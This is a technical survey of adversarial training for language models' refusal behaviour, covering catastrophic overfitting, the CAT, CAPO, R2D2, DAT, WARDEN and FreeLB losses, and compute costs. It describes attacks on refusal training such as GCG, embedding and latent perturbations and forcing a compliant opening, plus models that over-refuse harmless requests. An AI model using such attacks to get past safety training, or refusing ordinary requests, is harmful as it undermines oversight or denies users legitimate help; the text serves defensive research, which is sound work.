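An image classifier trained against a one-step attack can become more robust for a while, then lose all its robustness to multi-step attacks within a few updates. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting. The model overfits to the weak one-step attack rather than to its training examples, so it still resists that attack on new images.

The loss surface must be curved for a one-step attack to fail where smaller steps succeed. Suppose an attacker moves an input a fraction t of the radius in the direction of the gradient, and the log-odds of a harmful answer are −2 + 12t(1 − t). A one-step attack moves to t = 1, where the log-odds are back at −2 and the probability of the harmful answer is 0.12, the same as without an attack. Two steps of a quarter of the radius each reach t = 0.5, where the probability is 0.73. Training with only the one-step attack leaves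 out the inputs near t = 0.5, so it does nothing to lower the probability there.

*Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* (2022) proposes a similar explanation, that the network learns to handle examples near the edge of the region but not those in the rest of it. In its CIFAR10 experiments, the radius was 8/255, so each colour value could change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Training was stable with a step size of 10/255 but began to collapse at larger step sizes, first on images with steep gradients. A single-step attack therefore needs to reach the edge, but a very large step is risky.

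Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, caused the collapse on purpose by adding to each image a pattern that depended only on the image's correct label. At radii of 4/255 and 6/255, one-step training on the original images was stable. When the added pattern was about as strong as the attack, accuracy under a multi-step attack fell to zero, although accuracy on unattacked images stayed high.

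In one of these runs, the network used both the pattern and the original image until about the eighth pass through the data, then collapsed and relied on the pattern alone. A network trained with PGD on the same images kept using both. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues conclude that the collapse is a shortcut, since the network can rely on an easy feature that isn't robust as long as the surface is curved enough to defeat a one-step attack.

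### Detecting and preventing the collapse

Testing with the one-step attack can't reveal the problem, because the model appears to get better at resisting that attack. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), an image classifier's accuracy under ten-step PGD dropped abruptly at around the thirteenth pass through the data, while its accuracy under one-step FGSM jumped. Both changes occurred on training and test images.

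*Robust Single-step Adversarial Training with Regularizer* (2021) measures the difference between a model's outputs under one-step and seven-step attacks. Over 200 passes through the data, the difference grew rapidly around passes 30 and 180 during one-step training, but stayed steady during seven-step training. Because rapid growth can come as late as pass 180, a single early check isn't enough to establish that a model is stable.

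Taking more steps is the simplest way to prevent the collapse. *Multi-stage Optimization based Adversarial Training* (2021) also found that training on multi-step examples prevents it, and proposed mixing them with one-step examples and unmodified images to save computation.

Other methods keep the single step but change where it starts. Wong, Rice and Kolter, who described the collapse in 2020, thought that a random start inside the permitted region would prevent it. De Jorge and colleagues report that a random start prevents collapse only at smaller radii. One-step training still collapsed at a radius of 8/255 on CIFAR10 and 6/255 on photographs of house numbers. They instead added random noise of up to twice the radius, took a full gradient step, and didn't project the result back into the permitted region. This avoided the collapse and matched or beat a method that penalises curvature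 directly, while training three times as fast.

### Does it happen in language models?

These experiments all used image classifiers. It seems to be an open question whether language models collapse in the same way, and the two language model studies that used one attack step only partly answer it.

GCG's low success rate on Gemma trained with one-step attacks is encouraging but not decisive, because a badly distorted loss surface could make GCG's gradients misleading. The BERT results are stronger evidence against a collapse because some of the attacks didn't use gradients, but those results apply to classifiers.

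Gemma's training may also have been too short for a collapse to appear. CAPO made 360 weight updates. With a common batch size of 128, one pass through CIFAR10's 50,000 training images takes about 390 updates, so a collapse at the thirteenth pass comes after roughly 5,000 updates. These counts aren't directly comparable, because CAPO fine-tunes an already trained model and an image classifier usually starts from scratch. Still, one-step training that is stable for 360 updates may collapse in a longer run.

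Two findings also suggest that a collapse is possible. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reproduced it with a limit on the L2 norm, the kind of limit that CAT uses. Xhonneux and colleagues observed that harmful requests in common training sets tend to be commands with similar grammar, so refusal data can contain easy cues like the patterns that Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues added to their data. A model could learn to recognise that style and ignore the content. This is only an analogy, but checking for a collapse takes little computation.

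### Choosing a number

Ten steps is a reasonable starting point for embedding and latent attacks, because several teams have trained usable models with eight or ten. The evidence that ten steps are better than one is weak, so fewer are worth trying. He and colleagues estimate that eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the computation in latent adversarial training, so running four instead would cut the total by about a third.

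A trainer can choose the number as follows. The thresholds are rules of thumb.

1. Fix the radius and the norm. For each step count to be tested, set the step size so that the steps together could cover about twice the radius. For a one-step attack, use a step equal to the radius. This keeps the size of the attack the same while the count changes.
2. Run a long search, such as 50 steps from several starting points, on about 50 harmful requests that are not in the training data. Then run shorter searches on the same requests and choose the smallest count that achieves about 90% of the long search's effect on the loss. In the example with a and b, that would be three steps.
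3. Train two short trial runs, one with this count and one with twice as many steps. Compare them on ordinary tasks and on an attack that neither run used in training. If the results are similar, keep the smaller count.
4. Repeat the long search regularly during the full run. If the harmful answer stays improbable under the training attack but becomes much more probable under the long one, return to an earlier version of the model and train with more steps. One check with 50 requests and 50 steps from a single starting point takes 2,500 forward and backward passes. The attacks in a whole CAT run take about 62,000, so each check adds around 4%.
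5. Test the finished model with a much larger budget than the one used in training. Include at least one attack that doesn't use gradients.

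## Turning an attack into a weight update

When the inner search ends, the trainer has an input on which the model behaves badly and must decide what the model should output instead. For an image classifier, this is the correct label. A chat model writes text, so the trainer usually supplies two answers to each harmful request, a safe one to make more likely and a harmful one to make less likely.

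### The toward, away and utility losses

Let x̃ be the attacked request, y the safe answer and ŷ the harmful one. The attack may have changed tokens, embeddings or activations. CAT minimises a weighted sum of three terms:

$$\underbrace{-\alpha_t\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde{x})}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\underbrace{\alpha_a\log p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\tilde{x})}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\alpha_u\log p_\theta(y_u\mid x_u)}_{\text{utility}}$$

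The toward loss falls as the safe answer becomes more probable under attack, and the away loss falls as the harmful answer becomes less probable. The utility loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a harmless conversation, with request x_u and answer y_u, without an attack. Xhonneux and colleagues weight the three losses 0.5, 0.5 and 1, respectively.

The away loss alone would let the model shift probability from the harmful answer to anything else, including nonsense. The toward loss directs that probability to a sensible response. But a model that refuses every prompt scores almost perfectly on both losses, and only the utility loss penalizes this behavior.

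### Two ways to make an answer less likely

R2D2 has the same three terms but a different away loss. *HarmBench* defines it as

$$L_{\text{away}}=-\log\big(1-p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid\tilde{x})\big)$$

A model gives each token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the scores into probabilities. If a token of the harmful answer has probability p, the slope of R2D2's loss with respect to that token's logit is p, while the slope of CAT's loss is 1 − p. A larger slope pushes the logit down more strongly.

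| Probability of the harmful token | R2D2 loss | R2D2 push | CAT loss | CAT push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.9 | −0.11 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.1 | −2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | −9.21 | 0.9999 |

R2D2's loss pushes a harmful token's probability down most strongly while the token is likely, and the push fades once the token is unlikely. CAT's push grows as the token becomes less likely. Its loss has no lower limit, because halving the probability always lowers the loss by 0.69, even when the probability is already one in a billion.

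R2D2's version has its own weakness if the trainer applies it to a whole answer at once. An answer of 20 tokens with probability 0.7 each has a total probability of only 0.0008, so the loss would barely reduce that probability, even though the model is quite likely to start complying. Applying the formula to each token separately avoids this problem, and *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* defines its unlearning loss this way.

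Results with the two losses conflict. Xhonneux and colleagues tried R2D2's away loss with embedding attacks and couldn't find a model that was both robust and useful. Sheshadri and colleagues used it successfully in targeted LAT. The two studies used different data, safe answers and attacks, so it isn't clear that the loss formula caused the different results.

### The cut-off

In early CAT experiments, the away loss tended to dominate training, and the models stopped answering harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore added a cut-off c, below which the loss almost stops rewarding further progress:

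$$L_{\text{cut}}=\begin{cases}L & \text{if } L\ge c\\ 0.999\,c+0.001\,L & \text{if } L<c\end{cases}$$

For the away loss, the cutoff c is −5 on most models and −7.5 on Llama 2. Suppose c = −5 and the harmful answer's log-probability is already −8. The loss is then 0.999 × (−5) + 0.001 × (−8) = −5.003. Lowering the log-probability to −9 would reduce the loss by only 0.001, to −5.004, whereas without the cutoff the loss would fall by 1. A harmful answer at −2 is above the cutoff, so the model is still trained against it at full strength.

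The toward loss has a cut-off of 0.5. If the losses are averaged over tokens, as is usual, they change the model little further once tokens in the refusal have a typical probability of 61% and tokens in the harmful answer have a typical probability of 0.7%.

The formula in the CAT paper has the condition reversed, which would nearly switch off training on exactly the harmful answers that are still likely. This must be a misprint, because the paper describes a limit on low values, and its CAPO settings, which list cut-offs of −∞ and 0, make sense only as a way of turning such a limit off.

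Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, removed the cut-offs and report that this improved robustness. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), applies CAT's attack to a much more varied set of harmful requests. Akhondzadeh and colleagues later found that, on plain harmful requests, DAT had lowered the average log-probability per token of harmful answers by 105.8 on Qwen2.5 14B and by 23.3 on Llama 3 8B. A fall of 5 already makes a token about 150 times less likely, so most of this change cannot have had any practical use. Falls this large are to be expected when the away loss has no floor.

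### Learning a single refusal

In the same measurements, the DAT-trained Qwen's log-probability for CAT's fixed refusal, "Sorry, I can't do that.", rose by 4.0 per token, but its log-probability for 24 ordinary refusals that the original Qwen had written fell by 45.5 per token. The model had learned to produce one string, and other refusals had become almost as unlikely as compliance.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues also sampled 100,000 answers to plain harmful requests. The most common answer made up 99.66% of the DAT-trained model's answers, compared with 0.03% of the original model's.

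This matters when an attacker writes the beginning of the answer. Without a forced opening, the DAT-trained model almost always refused. When the first eight tokens of a compliant answer were forced, it no longer refused directly. It usually stopped or repeated itself, and in a minority of cases it complied. The broken answers are a sign that training never covered this situation, though a user may not mind whether the model refuses politely or breaks down.

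The gap arises because the loss depends on the model's predictions only along two fixed texts. If the bread assistant's texts are "Sorry, I can't do that." and "Sure, here is a soup recipe", no term measures what the assistant does after "Of course, start by chopping". Even within the harmful text, the away loss penalises only the listed next word. After "Sure, here is a", the model can lower the probability of "soup" by moving toward a refusal or toward "tomato soup", and the loss is the same. Akhondzadeh and colleagues prove that two models can have equal training loss while one always recovers from a compliant opening and the other never does. The proof assumes that a model's predictions after one opening can vary independently of its predictions after another. Real networks share weights between situations, so training may produce some recovery even though the loss doesn't require it.

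Training on more varied safe answers seems to help. Sheshadri and colleagues had Llama 2 write a refusal for each request. The most common answer from their released Llama 3 model made up 0.78% of samples, against 99.74% for the DAT-trained Llama 3. Akhondzadeh and colleagues drop the fixed text. Their method, adversarial self-distillation (ASD), trains the attacked model to match the word-by-word probabilities that an earlier copy of itself gives on the unattacked request. This raised the probability of every group of refusals they measured.

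### An attack that doesn't match the loss

CAT's attack takes no account of the safe answer, so it can miss the worst input for the training loss.

Suppose the search over the bread assistant's embeddings finds two permitted shifts. The remaining probability goes to other answers.

| Shift | "Sure, here is a soup recipe" | Refusal | Toward plus away loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 |
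| B | 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.61 |

CAT's attack selects A because 0.30 is more than 0.25. But the assistant still refuses most of the time under A and almost never under B, so it would learn more from training on B.

The two-part attack of Sheshadri and colleagues minimises

$$-\log p(\hat{y}\mid\tilde{x})-\log\big(1-p(y\mid\tilde{x})\big)$$

which is their toward and away loss with the two answers swapped. It comes to 2.12 for A and 1.44 for B, so this attack chooses B. The price is extra computation, because each attack step has to run the model on two answers instead of one.

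The mismatch isn't always harmful, because raising a specific harmful answer keeps the search on the behaviour the trainer wants to remove.

### CAPO and the frozen reference

If the toward and away losses have equal weight, their sum is the negative logarithm of the ratio of the safe answer's probability to the harmful answer's. CAT raises this ratio regardless of its value before training. CAPO compares it with the same ratio in a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference.

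The idea comes from preference optimisation. Suppose a reward r(x, y) measures how good an answer is, and the trainer wants a model π with high reward that stays close to the reference π₀:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. The best π multiplies the reference's probability for each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

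$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

where Z(x) is the rescaling constant. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the trainer compares two answers:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,\hat{y})=\beta h,\qquad h=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(\hat{y}\mid x)}{\pi_0(\hat{y}\mid x)}$$

The trainer can now work with h and needs no separate reward model. DPO puts βh through the logistic function σ to get the probability that the safe answer is the better one, and minimises −log σ(βh). That loss keeps falling as h grows. Identity preference optimisation (IPO) uses a squared loss with a fixed target instead, and CAPO adds the attack:

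$$L_{\text{CAPO}}=\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat{y}\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(\hat{y}\mid x)}-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^{2}$$

With β = 0.25, the setting for Gemma, the target for h is 2. The loss is lowest when the attacked model favours the safe answer e² (about 7.4) times as strongly as the reference did. The loss rises if h overshoots the target, so CAPO doesn't need CAT's cut-offs. The published formula has a minus sign before the squared term, which would drive h away from its target. This too must be a misprint, left over from the DPO version, where the sign is correct.

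Only the model being trained receives the attacked prompt. Suppose that on the clean prompt the reference model gives the refusal a log-probability of −2 and the harmful answer −6, a gap of 4 in favour of refusing. Under attack, the model being trained gives the refusal −5 and the harmful answer −3. Then h = (−5 + 2) − (−3 + 6) = −6, and the loss is (−6 − 2)² = 64. The loss is zero at h = 2, which requires a gap of 6 under attack, making the refusal about 400 times as likely as the harmful answer.

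If the reference also saw the attack and gave the same −5 and −3, its gap would be −2. The model could then reach the target with a gap of 0, where refusing and complying are equally likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that attacking the reference also made DPO training unstable. Chen and colleagues similarly object that DPO ties a model to a vulnerable reference on attacked inputs. They replace it in *SecPO*.

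A clean prompt helps only if the reference model behaves well on it. That may be why CAPO worked much better on Llama 2 than on Mistral when Zhang and colleagues retrained both. Before training, Llama 2 complied with 2.5% of plain harmful requests and Mistral with 80%. If the reference model strongly favours complying, the trained model may still comply after an improvement by a factor of 7.4.

CAPO's loss also depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Log-probabilities of −12 and −18 give the same loss as −2 and −8, although the refusal has become very unlikely in the first case. A small β also sets a very large target for the gap. In tests on Gemma, lowering β from 0.5 toward 0 raised the loss that remained after a GCG attack from 0.8 to 6.1, but MMLU fell from 38% to 25%, the score expected from guessing.

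CAPO uses no utility data. Its loss has a finite target and the reference model discourages large changes, so the model is less likely to collapse into refusing everything. This protection is indirect, because every training prompt is harmful and no loss term measures how the model answers ordinary questions.

### Keeping the model useful

CAT protects the model's ordinary behaviour by mixing in seven harmless examples for each harmful one. A batch of 64 therefore contains 8 attacked requests and 56 conversations from UltraChat, a public dataset of AI-written chats.

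Fine-tuning on such data teaches the model to imitate the dataset's answers, which may be worse than its own. An alternative is to penalise any change in the model's predictions on harmless prompts:

$$L_{\mathrm{KL}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{harmless}}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The KL penalty preserves the original model's probabilities for all possible next words, not just the one that appears in the dataset. It requires an extra forward pass through the original model. Sheshadri and colleagues used fine-tuning for Llama 2 and the KL penalty for Llama 3, and found that the penalty generally worked better. Hu and colleagues made the same change to CAT.

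Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B for one round with and without a harmless-data term, then asked it 250 harmless questions that look harmful. With the term, the model answered 75.6% of them after ASD and 40.4% after fine-tuning on refusals. Without it, the model answered 0% and 1.2%, respectively. Even with the term, the model answered fewer of these questions after more training. After three rounds of fine-tuning, no attack succeeded on the training requests, but the model answered only 3.6% of the harmless questions.

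A utility loss preserves helpfulness only on the kinds of prompts it includes. Xhonneux and colleagues found that R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?". The harmful training requests were mostly commands, so the model could keep all three losses low by refusing commands. Adding harmless requests in the same style as the harmful ones prevents this, and Akhondzadeh and colleagues used such prompts for half of Llama's harmless data.

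Harmless data is also key to keeping LAT stable, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, as is code that handles invalid numbers. One possible source of those numbers is the term −log(1 − p), which becomes infinite if p is so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1. Even with these measures, combining LAT with R2D2 was unstable. CAT limits the length of each weight gradient to 0.3, so a single extreme example can't cause a huge update.

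### WARDEN

All these methods average the loss over the harmful examples in a batch. If the model already resists most of the attacks, the average loss is low and the few attacks that still succeed have little influence on the update. WARDEN, which Zhang and colleagues published in May 2026, gives harder examples more weight. It leaves the attack and the utility loss unchanged, so a trainer can add it to CAT, CAPO or MixAT.

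Let P be the usual distribution, which gives each of the n harmful examples weight 1/n, and let Q be any other way of weighting them. WARDEN trains on the worst Q within a divergence ball, the set of weightings whose KL divergence from P is at most ρ:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_i]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\Big\}$$

Here L_i is the adversarial loss on example i, and κ is a small extra penalty on uneven weights. The radius ρ limits how unevenly the trainer may weight the examples. It is separate from the radius ε, which limits how far the attack may shift an embedding.

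Searching over all possible weightings sounds expensive, but a standard duality argument reduces it to a search over one number, λ:

$$\min_\theta\ \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\left\{\lambda\rho+(\lambda+\kappa)\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\frac{L_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right\}$$

In the weight update, each example counts in proportion to exp(L_i/(λ + κ)). A large λ gives the examples nearly equal weights, and a small λ puts most of the weight on the hardest examples. The penalty κ prevents division by zero when λ is 0.

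If four examples have losses of −3, −2, −2 and 1, plain averaging gives each a weight of 25% in the update. With ρ = 0.1, the best value of λ + κ is about 3.65, and the weights become 15%, 20%, 20% and 45%, with the largest going to the attack that still works.

Zhang and colleagues tested WARDEN on four models with 40 HarmBench requests. The table shows results for the version that recomputes λ at every update. Attack success is the average over plain requests, human-written jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. The last two columns show the share of 40 simple harmless requests that the model answered.

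| Model and method | Attack success | With WARDEN | Harmless requests answered | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAT | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Llama 2 7B, CAPO | 0% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% |
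| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

The best result is on Mistral with CAPO, where attack success fell by more than half and the model remained about as useful. On Zephyr with CAPO, attack success fell by almost half, but the model then refused more than half of the harmless requests. CAPO has no utility data to offset the extra weight on hard examples. Utility data doesn't always prevent such refusals, though. A second version of WARDEN, which learns λ gradually along with the weights, cut attack success on Llama 3 with CAT to zero, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%.

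WARDEN's gains over CAT are too small to be sure of. The CAT model that Xhonneux and colleagues had released for Zephyr scored 5.0%, and a released CAT model for Llama 3 scored 1.3%. Both did better than the corresponding retrained CAT and WARDEN models in the table. Zhang and colleagues also tuned ρ and κ separately for each model and method, but kept the published settings for the baselines. They didn't test PAIR, the attack CAT had most trouble with.

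Robustness depends heavily on the strength of the reweighting. On Mistral with CAPO, average attack success was 20.6% when the trainer recomputed λ at every update, 36.9% when the model learned it from a starting value of 5, and 53.6% when it stayed fixed at 5, which was worse than CAPO without WARDEN. The best radius was about 0.1, and larger values made the model less robust, perhaps because a few examples then dominated each update. Reweighting also can't train the model on attacks that the inner search never finds.

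## Reducing the cost of attacks during training

The inner search often takes more computation than the weight updates. Published estimates put the computation for R2D2's search over tokens at anywhere from 5 to more than 700 times that of a search over embeddings or activations.

### Counting passes

Researchers usually measure an attack's compute in passes, because the number doesn't depend on the hardware. One pass is one run of the model on one text, forward or backward. R2D2's five GCG steps per test case take 2,565 forward passes (513 per step) and 5 backward passes, or 2,570 in all. A ten-step embedding attack takes 20 passes.

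The weight updates need passes too. The model processes each attacked request twice, once with the safe answer and once with the harmful one, and each harmless conversation once. Each of these takes one forward and one backward pass. If every update uses a attacked requests and u harmless conversations, and each attack takes c passes, a run of T updates takes

$$N = T\,\big[\,a\,c + 2\,(2a+u)\,\big]$$

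Xhonneux and colleagues counted three complete runs in this way:

| | R2D2 | CAPO | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updates (T) | 2,000 | 360 | 780 |
| Attacked requests per update (a) | 32 | 64 | 8 |
| Harmless conversations per update (u) | 224 | 0 | 54 |
| Passes per attack (c) | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Total passes (N) | 165,632,000 | 552,960 | 234,000 |
| Share spent on attacks | 99% | 83% | 53% |

The headline claim that continuous training needs 299 times less computation comes from dividing R2D2's total by CAPO's. Dividing by CAT's total instead gives 708. The counts contain two small errors. A CAT batch has 56 harmless conversations, not 54, which raises CAT's total to 237,120. The CAPO count also omits the frozen reference model, which would add at most 46,080 forward passes, or 8%.

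Even if the attacks took no computation, CAPO would still need 17% of its passes and CAT 47% (last row of the table), which limits how much computation a faster attack can save.

### Recounting R2D2

The figure for R2D2 depends on the settings used to calculate it. Xhonneux and colleagues took the batch size from R2D2's code repository and counted 2,000 updates. *HarmBench* describes a run of 500 updates with 8 test cases each, which gives 500 × 8 × 2,570, or about 10.3 million attack passes, a sixteenth of the first count. With these settings, R2D2 needed roughly 19 times as many passes as CAPO and 44 times as many as CAT.

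The ratio to CAPO is well below the ratio of 128 for a single attack because R2D2 trained on 4,000 attacks in this version and CAPO on 23,040.

The figure of 19 may be too low, given the running time. If a full 20-minute GCG search had the usual 500 steps, 4,000 searches of 5 steps each should have taken about 13 GPU-hours, but the whole R2D2 run took 128. Weight updates and the overhead of starting many short searches presumably explain part of the difference. The run may also have attacked more test cases per update than the paper lists.

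### From passes to GPU time

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* gives the best evidence on actual running time, because Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 2 themselves, both with R2D2 and with embedding and latent attacks. By their count, R2D2 took 729 times as many passes but only about 36 times as many GPU-hours.

| Comparison with R2D2 | Unit | R2D2 needs |
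|---|---|---|
| CAPO, repository settings | passes | 299 times as much |
| CAT, repository settings | passes | 708 times as much |
| CAPO, *HarmBench* settings | passes | 19 times as much |
| CAT, *HarmBench* settings | passes | 44 times as much |
| Embedding and latent attacks, Sheshadri and colleagues | passes | 729 times as much |
| Embedding and latent attacks, Sheshadri and colleagues | GPU-hours | 36 times as much |
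| Latent attacks on text classifiers, He and colleagues | arithmetic operations per update | 5 to 22 times as much |

Counting passes exaggerates the difference in time between GCG and PGD because passes don't all take equally long. A GPU can process many GCG candidates at once, and it needs no gradients for them, so it doesn't have to keep every layer's activations in memory. PGD steps have to run one after another, and each needs a backward pass, which can take up to twice as long as a forward pass. A pass count also doesn't account for the length of the text, which affects how long each pass takes.

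The estimate from He and colleagues is lower partly because they used a version of R2D2 adapted to classifiers. The ratio was 22 on Llama 3.1 8B and between 5 and 6 on two smaller models.

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) of a small model is already fast. Xhonneux and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds per update with Mistral 7B on one A100, so 780 updates take about 42 minutes. Further speedups matter mainly for larger models, larger datasets and repeated runs to tune the settings.

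### FreeLB and the gradients that an attack throws away

In ordinary PGD training, each attack step uses the gradient with respect to the input and discards everything else. Only the final perturbation affects the weights. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, had the attack steps train the model as well. Their method works as follows for a batch of texts with embeddings X:

1. Start from a small random perturbation δ₀ and set the accumulated weight gradient g₀ to zero.
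2. Run the model forward and backward once on X + δ₀. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to both the weights and the perturbation.
3. Add 1/K of the weight gradient to the accumulated gradient, where K is the number of attack steps.
4. Move the perturbation a distance α in the direction that raises the loss, and project it back inside the radius if necessary.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 from the new perturbation until K steps are complete, then update the weights once with the accumulated gradient.

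In symbols, each attack step computes

$$g_t = g_{t-1}+\frac{1}{K}\nabla_\theta L(X+\delta_{t-1}),\qquad \delta_t=\Pi\left(\delta_{t-1}+\alpha\,\frac{\nabla_\delta L(X+\delta_{t-1})}{\|\nabla_\delta L(X+\delta_{t-1})\|}\right)$$

FreeLB's weight update is the same as one on a batch K times as large, containing the perturbed inputs from all K steps of the attack, so the method is named for "free large-batch". FreeAT, an earlier method for images, instead updated the weights after every attack step, so each perturbation was slightly out of date because it was computed using the previous weights. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the weights fixed until the attack ends.

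With ten steps, FreeLB needs ten forward and backward passes per example, only one fewer than PGD training, but it produces ten weight gradients instead of one.

Computing those weight gradients can also add to training time. A full backward pass computes gradients for the activations and for the weights, which take about equal amounts of work, but an attack needs only the activation gradients. If each set takes about as long as a forward pass, ten-step PGD training takes as long as 23 forward passes, and ten-step FreeLB, which computes both sets at every step, takes as long as 30. With three steps, both methods take as long as 9. LoRA trains few weights, so computing their gradients adds almost no time.

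FreeLB also trains on weaker attacks than PGD training does. In the earlier example, an attacker shifts two activations of the bread assistant in steps of length 0.5. The probability of a soup recipe is 0.27 before any shift and 0.38, 0.61 and 0.68 after the first, second and third steps. PGD training with three steps would update the weights using only the last point. FreeLB would average the gradients at the first three points and never train on the last, which is the strongest attack.

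### What FreeLB achieved

Zhu and colleagues aimed to make models more accurate, not to defend them against attackers. On GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks, FreeLB raised BERT-base's overall score from 78.3 to 79.4. For RoBERTa-large, a stronger model of the same type, the score rose from 88.5 to 88.8, with seven models voting on each task.

They also measured how far a 2,000-step embedding attack could raise the loss of RoBERTa-large on three of the tasks. In RTE the model judges whether one text follows from another, in CoLA whether a sentence is grammatical, and in MRPC whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table shows the score on unmodified text and then the median rise in loss, in ten-thousandths.

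| Task | Ordinary training | PGD training | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 86.7; rise of 5.1 | 87.4; rise of 4.7 | 89.2; rise of 3.0 |
| CoLA | 69.9; rise of 6.1 | 70.8; rise of 128.2 | 71.4; rise of 1.4 |
| MRPC | 91.7; rise of 102 | 91.2; rise of 57 | 91.2; rise of 36 |

The weaker average attack therefore did no harm here. FreeLB resisted embedding attacks better than PGD training on all three tasks and was at least as accurate. But the perturbations were very small, and the test covered only texts that every model classified correctly. Yang and colleagues cite later experiments in which such methods did little to stop attacks that change real words.

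During training, dropout switches off a random part of the network on each pass, so successive attack steps would normally be computed on slightly different networks. Zhu and colleagues kept the same parts switched off throughout each attack, which raised the median score on CoLA from 69.3 to 71.1. The median for ordinary training was 67.6.

FreeLB doesn't apply directly to refusal training because it assumes that the attacker and the trainer use the same loss with opposite signs. CAT's attack steps compute the gradient of the harmful answer's probability, which is useful for the away loss, but the toward loss would still need a separate pass on the safe answer.

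### Starting from an earlier perturbation

Starting the search from a perturbation that worked before also saves steps. R2D2 does this for tokens with its pool of suffixes. Yang and colleagues did it for embeddings, carrying each training text's perturbation over to the next pass through the data.

On 1,000 film reviews, perturbations from two successive training passes had the same sign in 77% to 97% of dimensions, which suggested that old perturbations were still relevant. Fast Adversarial Training (FAT) therefore keeps the old signs, chooses new random sizes and takes a single gradient step from there. The random sizes stop the attack from repeating exactly.

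FAT saves computation mostly by taking only one attack step, and its good starting point is meant to make up for having so few. A variant called FAT-I computes a new perturbation only on every I-th pass through the data and reuses the stored one in between. This takes an average of 1 + 1/I backward passes per example, compared with 2 for FAT. With I = 3 the average is 1.33, a third less, and no choice of I can save more than half. Yang and colleagues report that the variant loses little robustness.

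Storing perturbations can become a problem with large datasets. The film-review dataset has 25,000 texts with an average of 268 words, and BERT uses 768 numbers per token. At one token per word, that makes 5.1 billion numbers, or about 10 gigabytes at two bytes each. FAT needs only the signs, which fit into 0.6 gigabytes. Refusal datasets are much smaller, and CAPO goes through only about 1,150 requests per pass. It makes 20 passes, so it has many chances to reuse a perturbation, while CAT makes at most five passes.

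As with R2D2's suffixes, the model has already trained against each stored perturbation, so a search that barely moves from it keeps repeating an attack the model can resist.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) provides a recent example from a different field. It split the weights of a small language model into thousands of parts, and trained the split so that parts irrelevant to a given text could be switched off without changing the output. During training, an attack used PGD to choose which parts to switch off, and by how much, to disturb the output most. The attack carried its choices over from one training update to the next and took two extra steps before each update. The trained split held up moderately well against a 20-step attack, with a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, but the divergence rose to 25.3 against 160 steps. The experiment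 did not include a comparison with attacks that start afresh at each update, so carrying over the choices may not have caused this weakness. The results do show that a longer search can find much more damaging choices than a short one.

### Attacking a smaller copy of the model

Trainers can run the attack on a different model from the one they want to protect. In July 2026, He and colleagues proposed searching for latent attacks on a pruned copy of the full model, called a surrogate, and then applying the perturbation to the full model for the weight update.

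They pruned the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately and hold about two-thirds of a language model's weights. They ran a small sample of ordinary training data through the model and scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation. A neuron scores highly if it is active and the loss is sensitive to it. The copy keeps the neurons with the highest total scores.

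On Pythia 1.4B, trained to classify film reviews, removing a quarter of these neurons lowered the computation per training step by about 20%. GCG's success rate against the trained model rose from 26% to 33%. More pruning ruined the method:

| Neurons removed | How chosen | GCG success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 26% |
| 25% | Activation times gradient | 33% |
| 25% | At random | 95% |
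| 25% | Difference in activations | 97% |
| 50% | Activation times gradient | 89% |
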